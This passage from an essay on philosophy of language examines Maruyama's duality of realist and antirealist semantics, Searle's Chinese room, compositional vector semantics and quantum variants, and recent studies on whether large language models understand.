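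Whether either repair works depends on what Dummett meant by showing one's understanding. He wanted understanding to be conscious, but he also wanted speakers to be able to show all of it. The philosopher John McDowell, whose criticism Gaifman reports, argued that such a theory must either become a kind of behaviourism, with no place for the speaker's mind, or tacitly rely on hidden mental content. If the right behaviour is enough for understanding, the robot understands Chinese and Searle has to reject the manifestation principle. If understanding also requires consciousness, Dummett has admitted something that behaviour might not reveal, and Searle could say that the robot lacks it.

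### Realism and antirealism as two presentations of one structure

Maruyama does not side with Searle, or at least not with him alone. He thinks realist and antirealist accounts of meaning are dual, presenting the same structure in two ways. His evidence comes mainly from logic.

Model-theoretic semantics, which suits the realist, explains the word "and" in terms of truth. "A and B" is true in exactly those situations, or models, in which A and B are both true. Valid reasoning is also explained in terms of truth. *From Proof-theoretic Validity* (2022) sets out the logician Alfred Tarski's definition, on which a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every model in which they are all true. Proof-theoretic semantics, which suits Dummett, explains "and" by rules of inference. From A and B taken separately one may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" one may infer either part.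 On this account, someone who has mastered these rules knows what "and" means, and the explanation doesn't mention truth or anything outside language.

Not every set of rules can define a logical word. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. These rules let one infer "the moon is cheese" from "snow is white", by way of "snow is white tonk the moon is cheese". Maruyama (2016), in *Categorical Harmony and Paradoxes in Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, excludes tonk by requiring that a single two-way rule define each new logical word in terms of operations already available. He attributes the problem to an equivocation between two connectives that are harmless separately, one that always forms true sentences and one that always forms false ones. In an earlier talk, Maruyama (2012), in *Categorical Harmony and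 Degrees of Paradoxity*, had allowed that tonk might have a meaning even though it isn't a logical word, "since it is crystal clear how to use tonk."

Maruyama's two-way rule for "and" shows how he hopes to unite the two kinds of semantics. Under the rule, something leads to "A and B" exactly when it leads to A and leads to B. If "leads to" means that there is a proof from one sentence to another, this is a proof-theoretic account of "and". But "leads to" can also relate sets of situations, with one set leading to another when the first lies wholly inside the second. A set of situations then lies inside the set where "A and B" is true exactly when it lies inside the set where A is true and inside the set where B is true, which is the model-theoretic account. Category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them, covers both cases with one definition. Maruyama concluded in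 2012 that it provides a "third way in semantics", which excludes neither of the others.

One shared definition does not prove that two theories of meaning are equivalent, and Maruyama has been fairly careful about this. He wrote in 2017 that the realist conception of space as a collection of points and the antirealist conception of it as a structure of regions are "provably equivalent", but that the two conceptions of meaning are only "arguably" equivalent. In the 2016 paper on tonk, he had warned that the unification might make sense mathematically but not philosophically.

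Gödel's theorems give a reason to share this doubt. His completeness theorem shows that, in first-order logic, a sentence is provable from some axioms exactly when it is true in every model of them, so proofs and models match. But his incompleteness theorem, on which Lucas and Penrose relied, means that proofs in any one formal system never capture all the truths of arithmetic. Maruyama says duality breaks down here because there is more truth than the theories can capture. Truths that can't be proved are exactly what realists and antirealists disagree about, so the duality fails where it would matter most. An antirealist can reply that intuitionists don't confine proof to any single formal system, and that a truth one system misses may be provable in some other way. The two sides would then disagree about whether the duality has failed at all.

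Maruyama applied the same contrast to the mind in 2017, with Searle as his example of a realist and Alan Turing as his example of an antirealist. To a realist, he wrote, intelligence is more than simulated behaviour, and its mark is the intentionality of the mind. To an antirealist, "copycatting" is enough, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if people questioning it in writing can't tell it from a human.

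It is hard to see how duality could settle the dispute between Searle and Turing. Full duality would require every difference in understanding to correspond to some difference in behaviour, and Searle devised the Chinese room as a case where the understanding differs but the answers are the same. Calling the two views equivalent would therefore mean saying that Searle was wrong. Maruyama's theory also allows for a weaker relation, which holds when there is more to reality than anyone could reconstruct from observation, and this describes Searle's view of the mind quite well. But choosing between the two relations means deciding whether there is more to understanding than behaviour can reveal, which is what Searle and Turing disagreed about. Mathematicians could prove the equivalence for space because they had exact definitions of both points and regions, whereas Searle never offered a comparable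 definition of understanding.

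## What the argument implies for quantum and statistical language systems

Maruyama's chapter ends with a quantum version of the Chinese room, which draws on categorical quantum mechanics, the field of his supervisors Abramsky and Coecke. Coecke and two colleagues used the same mathematics to describe how the words of a sentence combine into a meaning. A computer that handled language this way would do something more sophisticated than matching symbols by shape, so it is a fair test of how widely Searle's argument applies.

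### A sentence as a calculation

Computational linguists had two main ways of representing meaning. One, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague, works out whether a sentence is true from the way its parts fit together. The other follows the linguist J. R. Firth's remark that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". It counts how often a word occurs near certain other words and puts the counts in a list, called a vector. If "dog" occurs 6 times near "eat", 5 times near "sleep" and 7 times near "run", its vector is (6, 5, 7). "Cat" will have a similar vector, because people write similar things about cats.

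Vectors of this kind capture degrees of similarity, but they don't show how to combine word meanings into sentence meanings. If we just added the vectors, "man eats hamburger" and "hamburger eats man" would mean the same. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, proposed using grammar to combine them. In their notation, a noun has the type *n*, and a transitive verb has the type *nʳ s nˡ*. The verb's two *n*s cancel against the nouns on either side of it, leaving *s*, the type of a sentence. Each cancellation corresponds to multiplying matching vector entries and adding the results. The verb therefore needs an entry for every pairing of a subject feature with an object feature. In the simplest case, where the meaning of a sentence is a single number, the verb is a matrix.

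A toy example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that each noun has two entries, one for how often it occurs in contexts typical of living things and one for contexts typical of food. "Man" is (1, 0) and "hamburger" is (0.2, 0.8). "Eats" is this matrix:

| | Object is living | Object is food |
|---|---|---|
| Subject is living | 0.2 | 1 |
| Subject is food | 0 | 0 |

To find the value of a sentence, we multiply each entry in the matrix by the matching entries for the subject and the object, and add the four results:

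- "Man eats hamburger": (1 × 0.2 × 0.2) + (1 × 1 × 0.8) + 0 + 0 = 0.84
- "Hamburger eats man": (0.2 × 0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 1 × 0) + 0 + 0 = 0.04

The words are the same, but the order now matters.

What 0.84 measures depends on where the numbers come from. If they come from counting words, it is roughly how well the sentence fits what people write. But Coecke and colleagues also work through a case where the numbers come from facts. Each man and each woman gets a separate dimension, and the matrix for "likes" has a 1 for every pair in which the man likes the woman and a 0 for every other pair. The calculation for "John likes Mary" then gives 1 if he likes her and 0 if he doesn't.

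The same calculation works for theories of meaning based on use and those based on truth, which fits Maruyama's view that they are two presentations of one structure. But the calculation can't be used to choose between them, because whoever fills in the matrix has already chosen whether to consult texts or facts. A table of ones and zeros also doesn't show whether there are some facts that no one could recognise.

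The theory is quantum only in its mathematics. The cancellations have the same form as those Abramsky and Coecke used to trace information through quantum teleportation, a procedure that transfers the state of one particle to another. An ordinary computer can do all the arithmetic, but the calculations can also run on quantum hardware. Coecke (2023) reported in *quantum picturalism quantum nlp and quantum ai* that his team had run them on an IBM machine in 2020.

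### The quantum Chinese room

Coecke also helped to use Searle's argument against his own theory, in a paper that Maruyama cites. In *‘Quantum linguistics’ and Searle’s Chinese room argument*, Bishop, Nasuto and Coecke recall a 2011 conversation about Coecke's method of doing quantum physics with pictures of boxes and wires. A person can derive quantum teleportation by sliding boxes along wires and replacing some of them according to simple rules, and Coecke expected that kindergarten children could do it. The three agreed that the children would not really be doing quantum physics, even if they discovered something new, unless they knew what the boxes and wires stood for.

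Bishop and colleagues reached the same conclusion about computers that process language this way. People who work in AI often object that Searle's rules, which pair one squiggle with another, are much too simple to produce understanding, so Bishop and colleagues imagined a rulebook that uses Google Translate. They accepted that the man in the room would gradually come to understand Chinese, because the translations would be in English, which he already knows. But a computer's processor knows no English. It is more like an English speaker trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Japanese dictionary. Coecke's theory supplies a better rulebook, but the processor still works on uninterpreted symbols, so they concluded that it would understand no more than Searle does in the room.

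Bishop and colleagues also describe a real Chinese room. In 1999 Rom Harré and H. Wang gave people who couldn't read Chinese a rulebook for exchanging thirteen characters. The participants used it to hold short conversations, such as one in which a person asked "thirsty?" and the other replied "beer!" None of them reported any sense of what the characters meant. Bishop and colleagues admit that an experiment can't establish a conceptual claim such as "syntax is not sufficient for semantics", and thirteen characters is also a very small language.

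Their reason for denying that the processor understands its own program is weaker. They say it understands the program no more than water understands its flow downhill, because both processes follow strictly from their present state and surroundings. But the same may well be true of neurons. The comparison also concerns only the processor, whereas defenders of the systems reply attribute understanding to the whole system.

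A quantum computer would make no difference to Searle's argument either. The man in the room could do its calculations with pencil and paper, though they might take him longer than the age of the universe. If he operated real quantum hardware instead, he would probably know even less about what was happening, because measuring the qubits partway through a calculation generally disturbs them.

Replacing symbols with vectors is a more interesting change. The man who multiplies 1 by 0.8 doesn't learn that the sentence is about a hamburger. But he could learn from the vectors, though not from the shape of a single character, which words people use in similar ways. These relations between words also seem to match relations between things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which a language model extended a mapping between words and a simple world to words not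 in its examples. It still succeeded when the researchers rotated the world, but not when they scrambled the mapping, which suggests that it relied on how the words were related to one another.

Searle could answer that a pattern of relations doesn't determine what it is a pattern of. In the toy example, we could rotate all the noun vectors and adjust the verb to match, and every sentence would keep its value, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which direction stands for food. This answer seems right for two dimensions and three words, but it is less clear for a vocabulary of many thousands, because far fewer arrangements of things in the world would fit the pattern. Vectors don't refute Searle's argument, but they make it harder to think of the man's symbols as meaningless squiggles.

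### Statistical learning and symbolic reasoning

Maruyama divides AI using two terms from Immanuel Kant. Kant's sensibility is our capacity to receive impressions through the senses, and his understanding is our capacity to bring them under concepts and make judgements. Statistical AI, such as a network trained to recognise cats in photographs, learns patterns from data, and Maruyama calls it the AI of "sensibility". Symbolic AI, such as Schank's story program, works with explicit rules, and he calls it the AI of "understanding". Since Maruyama takes intelligence to be, presumably, the capacity to reason, he places the debate about meaning on the symbolic side.

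Large language models don't fit either description well. Developers train them statistically, to predict the next piece of a text, but the text consists of judgements people have already expressed in words, and the models produce arguments of their own in words. Applying Maruyama's 2016 argument to these models extends it, because he published the chapter before they existed. He later wrote several papers on integrating symbolic and statistical AI, and one in 2021 on how compositionality emerges in natural language processing, but no title in his list of publications up to 2024 mentions language models.

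Statistical training can produce something very like a symbolic rule, without anyone programming it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe an example that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. To work out which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts the result to February. Just 28 neurons do the addition, and the model uses the same neurons for hours, weekdays and ordinary sums.

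In other cases, a model's accuracy depends on how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A person who had grasped the rule would do about equally well on both. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

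The two kinds of process can also compete within one model. Queloz and Beckmann describe a circuit that uses only a syllogism's form to judge correctly whether it is valid, alongside others that respond to how plausible its statements are. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. People make the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. So Maruyama's distinction still seems useful, but as one between processes in a single system. Kant himself thought human knowledge needs both sensibility and understanding.

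### When definition and use come apart

If speakers can show all of their understanding in use, as the manifestation principle requires, then whether a language model understands depends on how well it uses language. But people disagree about what counts as use. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) defends the linguist Mańczak's view that language is the totality of texts, organised by frequency. It treats "grounded meaning", a connection between words and things outside language, as a requirement of certain theories that should not be used to judge the models. On this view, a model that has mastered text has mastered language. Dummett would have asked for more, because on his account speakers must also be able to recognise, for example, that it is raining.

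Even with text alone, a model can do well at one task and poorly at another. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "haiku" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the same concepts in three ways.

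| Task, after a correct definition | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Judge whether something is an example | about 28% (guessing: 50%) |
| Produce an example | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

(The paper gives 55% for the first task, because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 100%.)

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. Asked to complete a poem, it then offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out", but when asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only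 a few predictable ways, which a few good questions can rule out.

This is probably too generous to people. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply, and the study didn't give the same tasks to a human comparison group. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on newer ones. The signs of progress within the study are mixed. When asked in a separate query to judge its own examples, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models graded their own answers to questions they had made up.

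The results are compatible with the manifestation principle, since someone who can define a rhyme scheme but not follow it has shown, in use, that they only partly grasp it. The results matter to anyone who wants to replace Searle's imaginary room with a real machine. Searle stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, but these models' answers were worse. Dummett could therefore have denied that the models fully understood without agreeing with Searle.

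That response becomes harder to give as models improve, and it might be impossible to give in parts of mathematics. Suppose an AI system settled a long-standing conjecture about high-dimensional polyhedra (shapes like cubes, but in more than three dimensions), and its proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step.

Proof-theoretic semantics explains logical words by the rules for inferring with them. On that view, this would be very strong evidence of understanding, because a system that could settle such a problem by valid reasoning would surely have mastered words like "every" and "if". The subject strengthens the evidence, since nobody learns about high-dimensional polyhedra by looking at them. A mathematician's use of "polyhedron" consists largely of inferences, and in this imagined case the AI would have made the right ones.

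Lean also follows the rules of inference perfectly, and few people would say that it understands polyhedra. But Lean would only check steps it was given, whereas the AI would have to find them, and a person who could check proofs but never find one would also show less understanding. This would not have persuaded Searle, because with enough time and paper, the man in the room could run the same program and hand out the proof without knowing that it was about polyhedra.

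### Searle's argument applied to language models

For a semantic realist, using language well is at most evidence of understanding it. Realism alone doesn't settle whether language models understand. A realist could hold that the models have grasped the conditions that make sentences true, and someone who denies this needs a further reason, such as the Chinese room argument.

Several recent critics argue much as Searle did, but about matrices rather than Chinese symbols. Queloz and Beckmann call them "deflationists" and give Bishop, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna as examples. According to the deflationists, a language model converts text into numbers, puts them through layers of mathematical operations and returns a probability for each possible next word. They think this describes everything the model does, so they see no reason to add that it understands. Bishop and Nasuto's recent defence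 of observer-relativity would give this argument separate support, because if some choice of interpretation always remains, the numbers may not have one correct meaning of their own.

*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) rejects Searle's argument for confusing competence in handling meaning with conscious awareness of it. The paper argues that a system can understand without being conscious, and that language models are sensitive to the structure of meaning as well as to symbols. Searle's evidence that nobody in the room understands Chinese is that the man isn't aware of understanding it. If understanding needn't be conscious, his unawareness proves little. But Searle could say that the paper has changed the subject, since he was asking about the kind of understanding the man has when he reads English.

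The paper treats meaning as an abstract domain in its own right and uses "quantum-like" mathematics to describe how context affects it in people and machines. So someone can reject the Chinese room argument and still regard meaning as independent of any particular mind. This view is close to semantic realism, which concerns what makes sentences true, but not the same. It differs more from Dummett's view that meaning comes from what speakers do. Maruyama's position allows for this combination because he argues only that accepting the Chinese room argument leads to realism, not that accepting realism leads to the Chinese room argument.

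Queloz and Beckmann disagree with the deflationists for a more practical reason. A doctor who consults a model about an unusual case has to decide whether to trust it. Knowing that it multiplies matrices doesn't help her, because it does that whether its diagnosis is good or bad. She needs to know whether its answer depends on how the disease works or on superficial associations between words. They argue that this amounts to asking whether the model understands, even if she uses a different word.

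Researchers can sometimes find out. In one experiment, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and upper abdominal pain to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked it for one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found that the description activated an internal representation of preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated representations of its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

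Searle could accept all of this. The man in the room would suppress or activate the same numbers by hand and still not know that there was a patient. Queloz and Beckmann use "understanding" to mean good internal organisation that controls what the model does, which Searle would have called a better program.

Queloz and Beckmann's account nevertheless bears on Maruyama's argument, because it conflicts with the manifestation principle. Suppose two models give equally patchy answers. One has a crude method and applies it consistently, while the other has an excellent method that cruder processes often override. Queloz and Beckmann would say that the second has the deeper understanding, although the difference may not show in either model's answers. They would also interpret GPT-4o's failure to rhyme as a possible case of real but unevenly applied understanding, which behaviour alone can't distinguish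 from no understanding.

Yet researchers can discover the difference by examining the models' internal workings. A person could therefore accept this account and still believe that no sentence is true unless somebody could recognise its truth. Like the follower of Brouwer, they would reject the manifestation principle without becoming a semantic realist, and they wouldn't need to appeal to private experience. Dummett would probably have replied that people learn and use a language without inspecting one another's brains, so what an inspection reveals can't be part of what their words mean.
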